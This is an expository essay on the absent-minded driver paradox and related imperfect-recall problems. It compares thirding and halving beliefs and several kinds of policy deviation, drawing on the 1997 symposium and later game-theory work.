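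Piccione and Rubinstein show that ordinary conditioning can also produce the thirding answer if the agent assigns probabilities to moments as well as to courses of events. Beauty would start with four combinations of coin result and day, each with probability 1/4. She sleeps through Tuesday if the coin lands heads, so waking rules out that combination and leaves three equally likely ones. On this account, she does learn something when she wakes. The four equal starting probabilities are the weak point, because on Sunday she knew what day it was and so had never given "today is Tuesday" a probability of 1/2.

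Thirding also has an awkward case. Halpern changes the coin so that it lands heads 99% of the time, and has the researchers wake Beauty once after heads but 9,900 times after tails. Before the experiment she is almost sure of heads. When she wakes, thirding makes her 99% sure of tails, although she always knew that she would wake. This still matches the frequency of wakings, since over many runs about 99 in every hundred follow tails. Someone who finds the result absurd is probably counting experiments rather than wakings, and only one experiment in a hundred involves tails.

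Halpern attributes the difficulty to not knowing the time. In his example, a woman forgets nothing but doesn't notice time passing. She hears that the experiment is over after one round if the coin lands heads and after two if it lands tails. She faces the same question as Sleeping Beauty, but without taking a drug. (Piccione and Rubinstein would still classify her as having imperfect recall, because their test counts repeated visits to the same information set and Halpern's does not.) Halpern starts with a standard way of assigning probabilities to what agents know when they always know the time, and extends it in two ways to agents who don't. One gives heads a probability of 1/2, and the other gives 1/3.

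### Why the trip seems worth more on arrival

The choice of rule affects how much the driver thinks his trip is worth. With p = 2/3, the rest of the trip is worth 4/3 from the first intersection, the same as from the bar, and 2 from the second. When a driver who follows the thirding rule arrives at an intersection, he raises his valuation from 4/3 to 3/5 × 4/3 + 2/5 × 2 = 8/5, even though he was already certain in the bar that he would arrive at one.

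Grove and Halpern (1997), in *On the Expected Value of Games with Absentmindedness*, argue that the value of a game to a player in the middle of it is not well defined under absent-mindedness until one adds further assumptions. As Piccione and Rubinstein report in their reply to the symposium, Grove and Halpern assign probabilities to pairs, each made up of a complete trip and a point on it, and compare two ways of doing so. One gives every pair a weight proportional to the probability of the trip, which leads to thirding. The other first divides the probability of the trip by its number of visits, which leads to halving. These are the resulting probabilities for the driver's trip when he stands at an intersection:

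| End of trip | Arrivals on the way | Payoff | Thirding | Halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disastrous area | 1 | 0 | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| Home | 2 | 4 | 4/15 | 2/9 |
| Motel | 2 | 1 | 8/15 | 4/9 |
| Expected payoff | | | 8/5 | 4/3 |

Halving removes the gap because each trip keeps the probability it had in the bar, so the expected payoff is still 4/3. Thirding doubles the weight of trips with two arrivals relative to the others, and here those trips have the higher payoffs. If they had the lower payoffs, thirding would make the trip seem worse on arrival. Suppose the first exit were worth 4, everything else were worth nothing, and the driver tossed a fair coin at each intersection. The expected payoff would be 2 in the bar but, under thirding, 4/3 at an intersection.

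Both figures are correct averages. Over 900 trips with p = 2/3, the driver collects a total payoff of 1,200, or 4/3 per trip. If he writes down the eventual payoff of his trip each time he arrives somewhere, his entries total 2,400 over 1,500 arrivals, or 8/5 per arrival. Grove and Halpern think that the assumptions behind the higher figure also remove the apparent paradox.

Under halving, every policy has the same value on the road as in the bar, and Schwarz takes this agreement as a reason to prefer halving. A fair coin, for example, is worth 5/4 in both places. Under thirding, the value at an intersection is 2/(1 + p) times the value in the bar. Since this factor changes with p, thirding can also affect which policy looks best from the road.

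But the halving rule reaches this agreement only by giving the driver a belief about his coin that conflicts with its known chance. If he weighted the values at the two intersections, 4/3 and 2, by his halving beliefs of 2/3 and 1/3, he would get 14/9 and not 4/3. To get 4/3, he has to value the trip at only 1 on the supposition that he is at the first intersection. The reason, which Schwarz derives, is that a halver's probability that the coin tells him to continue, given that he is at the first intersection, is p/(2 − p). This is 1/2 when p = 2/3, even though he is about to toss the coin and knows that it tells him to continue two times in three.

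If he trusts the known bias of the coin at both intersections, his estimate is a weighted average of 4/3 and 2, which equals 4/3 only if he is certain that he is at the first. Thirding therefore gives up the constant value, while halving keeps it by giving up the known chance of the next toss. The constant value seems easier to give up, because the nine hundred trips explain exactly why it changes, and nothing comparable explains why a coin should behave differently at the first intersection.

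In his contribution to the symposium, Halpern took the remaining option and let the driver be certain that he is at the first intersection whenever he reviews his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein find this hard to make sense of. Perhaps the driver reasons that if he wants to change the plan now, he would have changed it at the first opportunity, so this must be the first opportunity. But then he should also be able to learn something from not wanting to change it, and if he confirms the plan, he can't rule out that he has already confirmed it once.

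### The forgetful passenger's tickets

The driver chooses his own route, which complicates comparing his judgments at the bar with those on the road. Aumann and colleagues avoid this problem by using a forgetful passenger, who has no control over the car. For him, the $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car reaches the end of the road is a bad buy at the start but a good one on the way.

He knows at the start that he will reach the first intersection and buy a ticket there, but he has no reason to buy one at the start. At either point, a ticket wins with probability 1/4 and loses $5 on average. At the second intersection, it wins with probability 1/2 and gains $20 on average. He would like to buy only there, but he can't tell the intersections apart, so he has to follow the same policy at both. He reaches the first on every trip and the second on half of them, so buying at both gains him $5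 per trip on average. A ticket at the start would lose another $5 on average without helping him buy one at the second intersection.

Here is the whole trip for a passenger who buys at every intersection:

| Car leaves the road at | Probability | Tickets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First intersection | 1/2 | 1 | −$30 |
| Second intersection | 1/4 | 2 | −$60 |
| End of the road | 1/4 | 2 | +$140 |

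Aumann and colleagues see no inconsistency here, because the passenger's best plan, to buy at every intersection and not before, already allows for his change of opinion about a single ticket.

They also use the tickets to defend the thirding beliefs. A passenger who buys a ticket at every intersection buys 1.5 tickets and wins $50 per trip on average, so he breaks even at $33.33 per ticket. If that is also the fair price at an intersection, his probability of reaching the end must be 1/3 when he is at one, which requires a probability of 2/3 that he is at the first. Under halving, his probability of reaching the end stays at 1/4, so a ticket is worth $25 to him. He would turn down the $30 ticket and miss an average gain of $5 per trip, unless he takes into account that he buys at both intersections or at neither.

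Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, proves a general result of this kind. ("De se" beliefs are beliefs about oneself, including where or when one is.) In what he calls additive games, a thirder who judges acts by what they cause always maximises her expected payout as calculated in advance, while a halfer sometimes doesn't. The passenger's tickets form an additive game because each one adds its own gain or loss to the total. But Conitzer doesn't think the result settles which beliefs are correct, because an agent may act oddly in such examples for reasons unrelated to its beliefs. The halving passenger, for example, refuses or buys the ticket depending on how he counts his purchases, even though his beliefs are the same in both cases. Piccione and Rubinstein also found that halving can expose an agent to losing bets. They used the thirding rule in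 their own analysis but had no firm view about which rule was right.

Halving doesn't always keep an agent's probabilities constant either. Aumann and colleagues give an example without absent-mindedness, in which the passenger's probability of reaching a certain destination is 1/3 at the start and is sure to become 1/2 later. In a story with the same numbers, the car takes one of three equally likely routes. One crosses a red bridge, another crosses a blue bridge, and the third crosses the red bridge and then the blue one. The passenger sees the colour of the bridge he is on but forgets any bridge he has already crossed.

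On the red bridge, he may be on the red route or the route with both bridges, each with probability 1/2. On the blue bridge, he may be on the blue route or the route with both, again with probability 1/2 each. So whichever route he is on, he will reach a bridge and raise his probability for the route with both bridges from 1/3 to 1/2. A ticket that pays $100 on that route is worth $33.33 to him at the start and $50 on either bridge. He never visits the same information set twice, so thirding and halving give the same answers here, and both are plain conditioning. The halving rule guarantees a constant value when the agent is certain to reach one particular information set, as the driver is, but not when the agent is certain only to reach one of several.

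Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle seems to forbid such a change. It says, roughly, that if you know what probability you will give something later, you should give it that probability now. The passenger knows at the start that he will soon give a probability of 1/2, but he would be wrong to give it yet. Halpern argues that our confidence in this principle, and in similar arguments from betting and long-run frequency, depends on assuming that agents remember what they learn and know what time it is.

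### Whether a location is a proper state

Some critics would reject both rules because the driver's location depends on his own choices. In Leonard Savage's theory of expected utility, the standard one since the 1950s, the agent gives each possible state of the world a probability and uses the same probabilities to evaluate every act. This makes sense only if the acts don't affect the state. Piccione and Rubinstein suggest that one way out of the paradox is to stop using such probabilities to maximise expected payoff whenever the agent's actions at an information set affect how likely the points in it are.

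Exiting looked twice as good as continuing to the driver without a coin because he gave each intersection probability 1/2 when he evaluated both acts. But those probabilities are right only if his policy is never to exit. If his policy is always to exit, he never reaches the second intersection and gets 0. So if he is comparing policies, he has evaluated always exiting with probabilities that hold only under never exiting.

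The objection is weaker if the driver considers only his present action. His location depends on what he did earlier, and nothing he does at this intersection can change it, so he can treat it as settled but unknown, as Savage requires. He still has to derive the probabilities from the policy he believes he has been following. He also has to assume that his choice now tells him nothing about his choice at an earlier intersection, even though he would have faced the same question there with the same information.

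Gilboa tried to repair the states themselves, arguing that analysts should describe every problem so that no course of events passes through the same information set twice. With his two agents in place of the driver, each agent acts at most once, and the order in which they act doesn't depend on what either of them does, so ordinary conditioning works again. Chance picks each agent to act first with probability 1/2. An agent acts second with probability p/2, because the other agent must go first and then continue. Given that an agent acts at all, he is therefore first with probability (1/2) / (1/2 + p/2) = 1/(1 + p).

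This is the thirding rule again, so Gilboa still relies on location beliefs, though he gives them a more respectable origin. To do so, he adds a lottery that is not in the original story, which decides which of the driver's two agents goes first. Piccione and Rubinstein doubt that anyone in the driver's position would think of himself as two people who are equally likely to be called on first. Each of Gilboa's agents also learns something when his turn comes, because he might never have had one, whereas the driver was sure to reach an intersection.

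Comparing whole policies from the start is the only method that avoids location beliefs altogether, and it is enough for both the passenger and the driver. They need a probability for their present location only if they want to judge a single ticket or turn while holding the rest of the trip fixed.

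## Checking the policy from inside the decision

To tell whether his policy is worth following, a driver has to work out both how likely he is to be at each intersection and what else would change if he acted differently now.

Suppose the driver uses the thirding rule and has been following the policy that is best in advance, which is to continue with probability 2/3. At an intersection, he considers switching to a coin that continues with probability 1/3. If he would use the new coin for this toss only, he expects 8/5, the same as if he keeps the old one. If he would also use it at any later intersection, he expects 9/5 and should switch. If he assumes that he would have used it at any earlier intersection too, he expects 3/2 and should keep the old coin. His payoffs and belief rule are the same in all three cases, so the results differ only because he makes different assumptions about which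 tosses use the new coin.

### Three ways of acting differently

In a single-action deviation, the agent changes its action at the present point and keeps its behaviour fixed at every other point. In a forward revision, it changes its policy from the present point onward and keeps the past fixed. In a shared-policy deviation, it assumes the change applies at every point in the information set, including any it has already passed.

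| Deviation | Coin tossed now | Coin tossed later | Coin used to work out location beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-action | new | old | old |
| Forward revision | new | new | old |
| Shared-policy | new | new | new |

Let p be the old probability of continuing and q the new one. If the driver is at the second intersection, his expected payoff is 4(1 − q) + q = 4 − 3q. If he is at the first, he reaches the second with probability q, and his expected payoff there is 4 − 3p if he tosses the old coin or 4 − 3q if he tosses the new one. He weights the two intersections by his beliefs about where he is, which come from p unless the change extends to the past.

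This disagreement reflects two theories of rational choice. Causal decision theory counts only what an act would cause. Tossing a different coin at one intersection does not make the driver toss a different coin at the other, so this theory seems to recommend checking single actions. Evidential decision theory judges an act by what the agent should expect to be true if he performs it. The driver reasons from the same information at both intersections, so choosing a coin at one is excellent evidence that he chooses it at the other. This theory therefore seems to recommend checking the choice of coin for both intersections together. Schwarz makes both connections, but he is much surer of the one involving evidential decision theory.

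Forward revision also fits causal decision theory if the driver's present choice can bind him later. The Arbital encyclopedia article *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* classes both forward revision and the single-action check as causal analyses. In both, the driver's choice has no effect on how he reached his present location. They differ over whether that choice also settles his next one, which causal decision theory does not determine without further facts about the driver.

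### The single-action check in full

With p = 2/3, a driver who follows the thirding rule gives the first intersection a probability of 3/5 and the second 2/5. If he is at the first and continues, he comes to the second with his old coin, and the rest of the trip from there is worth 2. His two actions compare as follows:

- exit now: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5
- continue now: 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

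Both actions are worth 8/5, so any random choice between them is also worth 8/5. The driver therefore gains nothing by changing a single action, which makes the policy locally self-ratifying. Piccione and Rubinstein worked out this case in their original paper. They called their method the "modified multiselves" approach because it treats the driver as a series of selves, each taking the others' behaviour as given.

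For any other p, exiting now is worth 4p/(1 + p) and continuing now is worth (4 − 2p)/(1 + p). Continuing therefore has an advantage of

(4 − 6p)/(1 + p).

Continuing has a higher expected payoff than exiting when p, the driver's probability of continuing, is below 2/3, and a lower one when p is above 2/3. If p = 1/2, he expects 2 from continuing and 4/3 from exiting, so he would rather continue. If p = 3/4, he expects about 1.43 from continuing and 1.71 from exiting, so he would rather exit.

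The numerator, 4 − 6p, is also the slope of the expected payoff that the driver calculated in the bar. A small increase in p affects the trip at both intersections, and the slope weights each effect by how often the driver reaches that intersection. The thirding rule weights the intersections in the same proportions, so the check at an intersection and the calculation in the bar give the same p. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the two agree well beyond these payoffs.

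However, the check gives the driver no reason to toss his coin. At p = 2/3, he expects to do equally well by simply exiting. Schwarz finds this reasoning circular. The driver is indifferent only if he is certain that he continues with probability 2/3 at any intersection he reaches. But if he is indifferent, he has no reason to use the coin, so it is unclear how he can be certain that he does. If he assumed a slightly lower probability of continuing, he should continue for sure, and if he assumed a slightly higher one, he should exit for sure.

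Game theorists know this difficulty well. In matching pennies, a player whose opponent tosses a fair coin does as well on average by always playing heads as by tossing a fair coin too. Players justify tossing the coin as part of an equilibrium, in which nobody has a reason to act differently, rather than by any gain from the single toss. A driver who has made a plan can similarly answer Schwarz's question by saying that he expects to use the 2/3 coin because he decided on it in the bar. The check then only has to show that he has no reason to abandon the plan. The circularity is harder to avoid for a driver who never made one.

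The method still works if another motel stands at the first exit, so that leaving there is worth 1 instead of 0. Schwarz says it fails in this case, and argues more generally that it works only for special payoffs. At p = 1/2, the thirding driver gives the first intersection a probability of 2/3. Exiting is then worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2, and continuing is worth 2/3 × 5/2 + 1/3 × 1 = 2. Tossing a fair coin is also the best policy he could choose in advance. Schwarz makes a sounder complaint that the check shows whether a policy passes but does not rank the policies that fail, so it cannot help the driver choose between two coins that both fail.

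### Six self-consistent policies

Each of the three kinds of deviation can be paired with either of the two belief rules, which gives six checks. For each check, one can look for a self-consistent probability p, meaning one that the driver would not want to change given the beliefs that go with p.

Take forward revision with thirding first. If the driver gives the first intersection probability α, his expected payoff from switching to q now and later is

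α(4q − 3q²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3q).

Piccione and Rubinstein find that this is highest at q = (7α − 3)/(6α), or at 0 if that number is negative. Under thirding, α = 1/(1 + p), so the best q is (4 − 3p)/6. Starting from 2/3, the driver switches to 1/3. But if he would make that switch at any intersection, he has been following 1/3 all along, and his beliefs should reflect it. He then gives the first intersection probability 3/4 instead of 3/5, and prefers q = 1/2. Repeating the reasoning gives 5/12, then 11/24. Each step halves his distance from 4/9, alternating sides, and at 4/9 he has no reason to switch. Piccione and Rubinstein call this policy, which exits with probability 5/9, the only "time consistent" one.

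It has a low p because exiting gets the driver home if he is at the second intersection, and he believes that changing his policy now cannot undo his having got that far. He accounts for the danger of exiting if he is still at the first intersection, but he ignores the fact that a driver with a greater tendency to exit reaches the second intersection less often.

In a shared-policy deviation, his beliefs move with the policy he is considering. Under thirding, he expects

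(8p − 6p²)/(1 + p)

from a policy p. This is highest at p = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.528, where he expects about 1.67 compared with 1.6 at p = 2/3. Yet from the bar, the new policy is worth less, about 1.275 instead of 1.333.

Over 900 trips, the coin with p = 2/3 gives the driver 1,500 arrivals at intersections and a total payoff of 1,200. The coin with p = 0.528 gives him about 1,375 arrivals and a total of about 1,148. If he writes down the trip's eventual payoff at each arrival, his average entry is higher with p = 0.528, even though he earns about 52 less. The average rises because the number of arrivals falls by a larger proportion than the total payoff. Commenters on Wei Dai's post blame the double counting of trips that pass both intersections. Under thirding, a shared-policy deviation leads him to maximise the average of his estimates instead of his average payoff per trip.

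Halving makes the driver more confident that he is at the first intersection, where continuing is the better action. At p = 2/3, he assigns probability 2/3 to being at the first intersection, so exiting now is worth 4/3 and continuing now is worth 5/3. The policy that is best in advance therefore fails the single-action check. The two actions are equally good when 3p² − 13p + 8 = 0, so p = (13 − √73)/6, or about 0.743. With forward revision, the condition becomes 6p² − 19p + 8 = 0, so p = 1/2.

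Under halving, a policy is worth the same on the road as in the bar, so with a shared-policy deviation the driver maximises 4p − 3p² again and gets 2/3. These are the six results:

| What changes with the driver's choice | p under thirding | Value from the bar | p under halving | Value from the bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present action only | 2/3 | 1.333 | 0.743 | 1.316 |
| Present and later actions | 4/9 | 1.185 | 1/2 | 1.250 |
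| Actions at every intersection | 0.528 | 1.275 | 2/3 | 1.333 |

Two of the six checks lead to the policy that is best in advance: thirding with single-action deviations, and halving with shared-policy deviations. If the driver swaps the belief rules but keeps the deviations, he loses in both cases. This weakens the argument from the driver's problem to either rule. Schwarz holds that the problem favours halving because a halver reaches 2/3, but that follows only if the driver also takes his choice to cover every intersection. Someone who thinks he controls a single action could use the same problem to argue for thirding.

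The halver who checks single actions gives up less than 0.02 per trip, while the thirder who revises forward gives up about 0.15. Both still do better than a driver with no coin, whose best policy is worth 1.

In the halving column, the shared-policy figure of 2/3 depends on valuing complete trips. A commenter on Dai's post instead weighted the values at the two intersections by halving beliefs, while still using the coin's known chances. This puts the highest value at p = 0.577. Schwarz would reject this calculation because, on his account, a halver who supposes that he is at the first intersection must also change his view of how the coin will land.

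With p = 0.743, the halving driver values exiting outright and continuing outright equally, at about 1.49. But if he follows Schwarz in adjusting the chances of the coin, which the thirder doesn't need to do, he values tossing it at only 1.32. Schwarz concludes that no policy passes the single-action check for such a driver. He can accept 0.743 as a policy only if he trusts the coin to behave as it always does.

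### Who controls what: the replies of 1997

In their rejoinder, Piccione and Rubinstein sorted the symposium papers by whether the agent has a planning stage and whether it can control its behaviour on later occasions. Most contributors arrived at p = 2/3, but they disagreed on these two points.

Aumann and colleagues observe that a driver at an intersection controls only what he does there, so he should hold his action at the other intersection fixed while he compares exiting with continuing. He also knows that the same reasoning applies at both intersections, so he should accept an answer only if it is the same at both. Together, these two requirements give the single-action check with thirding. They think he can coordinate his two actions only at the planning stage, before he sets out, because he cannot control from one intersection what he will do at a later one.

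Schwarz finds the two observations hard to combine. If the driver is certain that he will choose the same coin at both intersections, he should ignore any possibility in which he chooses different ones, including a single-action deviation. Schwarz suspects that even a causal decision theorist should agree, because the probability that the driver holds fixed describes what he does at any intersection, including the one he is at, so his present choice affects it.

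This objection would rule out too much. Once the driver has settled on a plan, he is also certain that he won't depart from it, yet he can still ask whether departing would be better. To evaluate an act, an agent often has to consider something it is sure it won't do. But Schwarz does show that the check tests only whether a single, isolated departure would be better. If the driver finds a good argument for departing at one decision point, the same argument applies at the others, so his departure would not be isolated.

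Gilboa removed the difficulty by replacing the driver with two agents. In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* (1997), he argues that the paradox comes from a way of modelling decisions that breaks basic, often unstated, rules of decision theory. His version has no planning stage. Each agent takes the other's behaviour as given, and both want the highest payoff for the trip. If they continue with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the expected payoff is the average over the two possible orders:

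1/2 × p₁(4 − 3p₂) + 1/2 × p₂(4 − 3p₁) = 2p₁ + 2p₂ − 3p₁p₂.

The first agent gains by continuing more often if 2 − 3p₂ is positive, loses if it is negative, and is indifferent when p₂ = 2/3. The same holds for the second agent with p₁ in place of p₂, so the only equilibrium in which both behave alike is p₁ = p₂ = 2/3. Its value is 4/3, the same as that of the driver's best policy.

But the agents could also behave differently from each other. If one always continues and the other always exits, neither can do better by changing. This is the equilibrium that Piccione and Rubinstein raised against Gilboa, and the driver cannot reach it. It is worth 2, because the agent who exits comes first half the time, when they get 0, and second half the time, when they get 4.

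The driver has no way to tell which agent he is. Suppose that one exit has a red sign and the other a blue one, and that he doesn't know which comes first. He still wouldn't know where he is, but he could decide to exit at red and continue at blue, and that plan is worth 2. He could carry out Gilboa's second equilibrium on this road, but not on the original one, where nothing distinguishes the exits. The two-agent game therefore matches the driver's problem only if the agents are required to act alike. This requirement is reasonable, since they have the same information and aims, but it comes from the driver's story. If the agents could agree on roles beforehand, they would choose the second equilibrium.

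Lipman noticed that Gilboa's argument is essentially the same as that of Aumann and colleagues, in a different form. Each of Gilboa's agents holds the other's behaviour fixed, has thirding beliefs about when he acts, and looks for an answer that both can share. In Aumann and colleagues' version, the driver does the same, but holds fixed his own action at the other intersection. Gilboa reaches 2/3 without a planning stage, while Aumann and colleagues use one to settle what the driver expects himself to do.

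Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, allows somewhat more control. In his example, an agent can take a payoff of 3 at once or accept 2 and enter a game of chance. If it enters, it sees whether chance has moved left or right, each with probability 1/2, and can then keep the 2 or stake it on naming the direction. By the time it has to name one, it has forgotten what it saw. It ends with 5 if it correctly names left, 6 if it correctly names right, and nothing if it is wrong. The best plan is to enter, keep the 2 after left, stake it after right, and name right. The expected payoff is (2 + 6)/2 = 4.

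Suppose the agent is following this plan and sees chance move left. Under forward revision it should stake the 2 and name left, for a payoff of 5. Battigalli asks how it could carry this out. By the time it names a direction, it has forgotten its change of mind. Its original plan was to stake the 2 only after chance moved right, so it concludes that chance moved right, names right and gets nothing.

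Battigalli therefore lets an agent change its present action and also its behaviour at information sets that its original plan would never have reached. If the later self arrives at one of these, it can infer that the plan has changed. At an information set that the plan does reach, the later self cannot infer this from arriving, so it keeps to the plan. The driver has only one information set, which every policy reaches, so in his case Battigalli's rule reduces to the single-action check and gives 2/3.

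Piccione and Rubinstein agree that this suits teams whose members cannot communicate well. But an agent that cannot pass on what it has seen, like the observer in their battlefield example, may still be able to pass on an order. Likewise, a person may forget a detailed report but remember the decision it led to.

Battigalli answered this in his own paper, arguing that if the agent can alter what its later self believes or does, the analyst should include that ability in the tree, which makes it a different problem. In his example, an agent that could remember "name left" would make a better plan from the start, staking the 2 whatever it saw, and would get (5 + 6)/2 = 5.5. It would no longer want to change that plan partway through. His argument seems stronger here, because an agent that remembers an order that depends on what it saw is in effect remembering what it saw.

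Halpern reached 2/3 by forward revision because his driver is certain he is at the first intersection whenever he revises his policy. With α = 1, Piccione and Rubinstein's formula for the best revision gives (7 − 3)/6 = 2/3. The driver is then in the same position as in the bar, with the whole trip ahead of him.

Lipman also described the alternative that these authors had rejected. A driver at an intersection may assume that he will follow the policy he picks both now and at any later intersection. If he gives each intersection its thirding probability, the only policy consistent with this assumption is to exit with probability 5/9. Lipman denied that there is one true way to model how an agent with imperfect recall sees its situation, and he thought much of the debate was misguided because it assumed there is.

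### Does the problem force one view of control?

Piccione and Rubinstein took up Lipman's point in their rejoinder. The decision tree does not specify whether a driver who reconsiders his policy is deciding about one toss or about the rest of the trip, so they see no reason to rule out either in advance. Aumann and colleagues had called control over a later intersection a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein asked in reply what mysterious process would lead a driver to treat a change of action as having no bearing on what he does when the same circumstances arise again.

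The single-action view still has many supporters. In *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) find it hard to make sense of a forgetful player controlling her future actions. They adopt the single-action view for games with several players, partly because it guarantees an equilibrium in policies that randomise afresh at each decision. Without the single-action view, a game can lack such an equilibrium. In their example of such a game, a policeman chases the absent-minded driver and must wait either at the first exit or at the end of the highway, while a camera guards the second exit. The driver gets 1 for escaping and 0 otherwise.

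If she continues with probability p and the policeman waits at the first exit with probability w, she escapes with probability p²w + (1 − p)(1 − w). For any fixed w, this probability is convex in p, so her best policy in advance is either always to exit or never to exit. The policeman can catch her if he anticipates which one she chooses, but she would then do better to switch to the other, so no pair of policies is stable.

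If the driver can change only a single action, each player can be made indifferent. She gains nothing by a change when 1 − w = 2pw, and the policeman gains nothing when p² = 1 − p. Both conditions hold at p ≈ 0.62 and w ≈ 0.45. She then escapes 38% of the time, but if the policeman kept to his policy, she could escape 55% of the time by always exiting. The single-action view gives an answer here because it excludes that change of policy.

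Lambert and colleagues grant that an analyst may want to give some players more control over their future actions than this view allows, and they regard their equilibria as complementary to the traditional ones. They find their approach especially suitable for an organisation whose members share a goal but cannot coordinate. In such an organisation, a member who departs from instructions changes one action, and the other members carry on as before.

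Piccione and Rubinstein are right that the tree leaves the question open. It shows what the driver can tell apart and which actions are available, but not how long a decision made on the road stays in force. Lipman's pluralism is justified to that extent, but further details can settle which view better fits a particular version of the story.

Forward revision is clearly useful when the driver gets only one chance to reconsider. Suppose an autopilot drives the car while he sleeps, using a coin that continues with probability 2/3. On rare occasions it wakes him at an intersection, picked at random from all arrivals on many trips, and offers him a new coin for the rest of the trip. Three in five of these offers come at the first intersection and two in five at the second. With a coin that continues with probability 1/3, his average payoff is 1 from the first intersection and 3 from the second.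 Switching to that coin therefore gives him 3/5 × 1 + 2/5 × 3 = 9/5 on average, compared with 8/5 if he declines. He is right to switch, and there is no paradox, because he did not account for the offer when he made his plan in the bar.

The original driver reconsiders at every intersection. If he adopts the new coin at the second, he had already adopted it at the first, and his average payoff is then 1 instead of 9/5. He also can't count on his decision to last, since he will forget it and decide again. Piccione and Rubinstein concede this when they call it naive for an agent to expect commitment if it knows that it may revise its plan later. Forward revision therefore requires the driver to assume that he did not reconsider before and will not reconsider again, even though his situation is the same each time.

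His bad memory creates a further difficulty, because a new policy stays in force only if something stores it. If he swaps the coin in his pocket and can recognise the new one at the next intersection, he knows he has already passed an exit. He should then go home for a payoff of 4, and a driver who realised this in the bar would plan to swap coins at the first intersection as a memory aid. Forward revision therefore works only if the change lasts and the driver cannot detect it, as with an autopilot that hides its settings. Halpern saw that information sets do not represent what an agent knows about the policy it is using, and proposed a richer model that does.

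Single-action deviations suit cases where one action changes and the others stay fixed. This happens when a driver's hand slips on the wheel or he gives way to an impulse, or when a courier disobeys a dispatcher's standing instructions while his colleagues follow them. But if the driver changes his mind because of an argument he would find equally persuasive at the other intersection, his action there would change too. A shared-policy deviation describes that change better, even though he cannot alter what he did earlier.

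Aumann and colleagues challenged Piccione and Rubinstein to produce an explicit scenario that displays a paradox. They replied that this was like asking to meet the barber who shaves exactly the people who don't shave themselves. No such barber can exist, since he would shave himself if and only if he did not. If the scenario must include a process of reasoning that makes the driver consistent, they said, then of course no paradox will appear. The comparison is a fair reply to the demand, but it also concedes that a description can sound coherent and fit nobody. A driver who would reconsider at every intersection, yet treats each reconsideration as the only one, has likewise made incompatible assumptions about himself.

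## When several policies pass the local check

Suppose an agent must choose A or B twice and can't tell the two occasions apart. It gets 10 if it chooses A both times, 6 if it chooses B both times, and nothing if its choices differ. If it chooses A with probability q each time, its expected payoff is 10q² + 6(1 − q)².

Always choosing A is the best policy, worth 10. But suppose the agent follows the policy of always choosing B and considers changing only its present act. Since its other act is B, choosing A now is worth nothing and choosing B is worth 6, so it has no reason to change.

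For other values of q, choosing A now is worth 10q and choosing B now is worth 6(1 − q). These are equal when q = 3/8, so this policy also passes the single-action check.

| Probability of A (q) | Value of A now | Value of B now | Expected payoff from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 3/8 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

All three policies are locally self-ratifying. Yet q = 3/8 is the worst policy available, because the expected payoff equals 3.75 + 16(q − 3/8)². The choice of belief rule doesn't matter because the agent always acts twice, so thirding and halving both give each occasion a probability of 1/2.

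Raising the prize for two As, even to a million, would not help an agent that always chooses B, because choosing A just once would still be worth nothing.

The driver had only one policy that passed the local check, but he would have three if the places along his highway came in a different order. Suppose the motel (worth 1) is at the first exit, the disastrous area (0) is at the second, and his home (4) is at the end of the road. His best policy is never to exit, and it passes the check. Always exiting also passes, because under that policy he knows he is at the first intersection, and continuing just once would take him to the second, where he would exit into the disastrous area. The third policy is to continue with probability 1/8 at each intersection, which has an expected payoff of 15/16, slightly worse than the motel.

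### Why the best policy always passes

Although a bad policy can pass the single-action check, the best policy always passes it if the agent uses the thirding rule and can randomise with any probabilities. Piccione and Rubinstein proved this by comparing a small change of policy with a change of a single action.

Suppose an agent raises the probability of some action by a tiny amount ε at every point in an information set. This occasionally changes what the agent does at one of those points, but the probability that it changes what the agent does at two of them is only of order ε². If ε is small enough, the double changes hardly matter, so the effect on the expected payoff is close to the sum of the effects of single changes, each weighted by how often the agent reaches that point. The thirding rule weights the points in the same proportions.

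Tewolde and colleagues state the result as an exact identity:

slope of U in an action's probability = (expected visits to the information set) × (value of taking that action now).

Here U is the ex ante expected utility, and the value on the right uses thirding beliefs and holds the agent's behaviour at all other points fixed.

The driver visits 1 + p intersections on average, and his slopes are 4 − 2p for continuing and 4p for exiting. He can continue more often only by exiting less often, so the net slope is the difference, 4 − 6p, which is also the slope of the expected payoff he calculates in the bar. At p = 1/2 the net slope is 1, so raising p to 0.51 should add about 0.01 to his expected payoff. It adds 0.0097, and the 0.0003 shortfall comes from changing his behaviour at both intersections on the same trip.

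The best policy always passes the check. If it failed, then at some information set that the agent reaches, it would sometimes take an action that is worth less than another. Moving a little probability from the worse action to the better one would then raise the expected payoff from the start, which is impossible because no policy has a higher expected payoff than the best one.

The proof depends on small changes being available. A driver without a coin can't make them, so his best policy, never exiting, still fails the check. The same is true of a driver whose only coin is a fair one. His best policy is to use it, which is worth 1.25, but at an intersection he would rather continue outright, and always continuing is worth only 1. A failed check therefore shows that the agent could do better by shifting its probabilities slightly towards the favoured action, but not that always taking that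 action would be an improvement.

### How the checks nest

The shared-policy check with halving also accepts every policy that is best in advance, and it rejects more of the others. If the agent has several information sets, this check considers a new policy for one set at a time and holds the agent's behaviour in the other sets fixed. The two checks are related as follows:

- every policy that is best in advance passes the shared-policy check with halving
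- every policy that passes the shared-policy check with halving also passes the single-action check with thirding

Tewolde and colleagues credit this result to a 2022 working paper by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, and also cite earlier work by Piccione and Rubinstein.

The best policy passes the shared-policy check because of how halving assigns probabilities. Under halving, each course of events that reaches the information set gets its prior probability divided by the probability of reaching the set. Nothing the agent does inside the set can affect whether it gets there for the first time, so the divisor is the same whatever policy it considers. Courses of events that never enter the set are also unaffected. The change that looks best from inside the set is therefore the change that most raises the ex ante payoff, and if the whole policy is already the best, no change can raise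 it.

The second statement follows from the slope identity. If no new policy for the information set would raise the ex ante payoff, no small shift in probability would either, so no action can be worth more than those the agent already takes.

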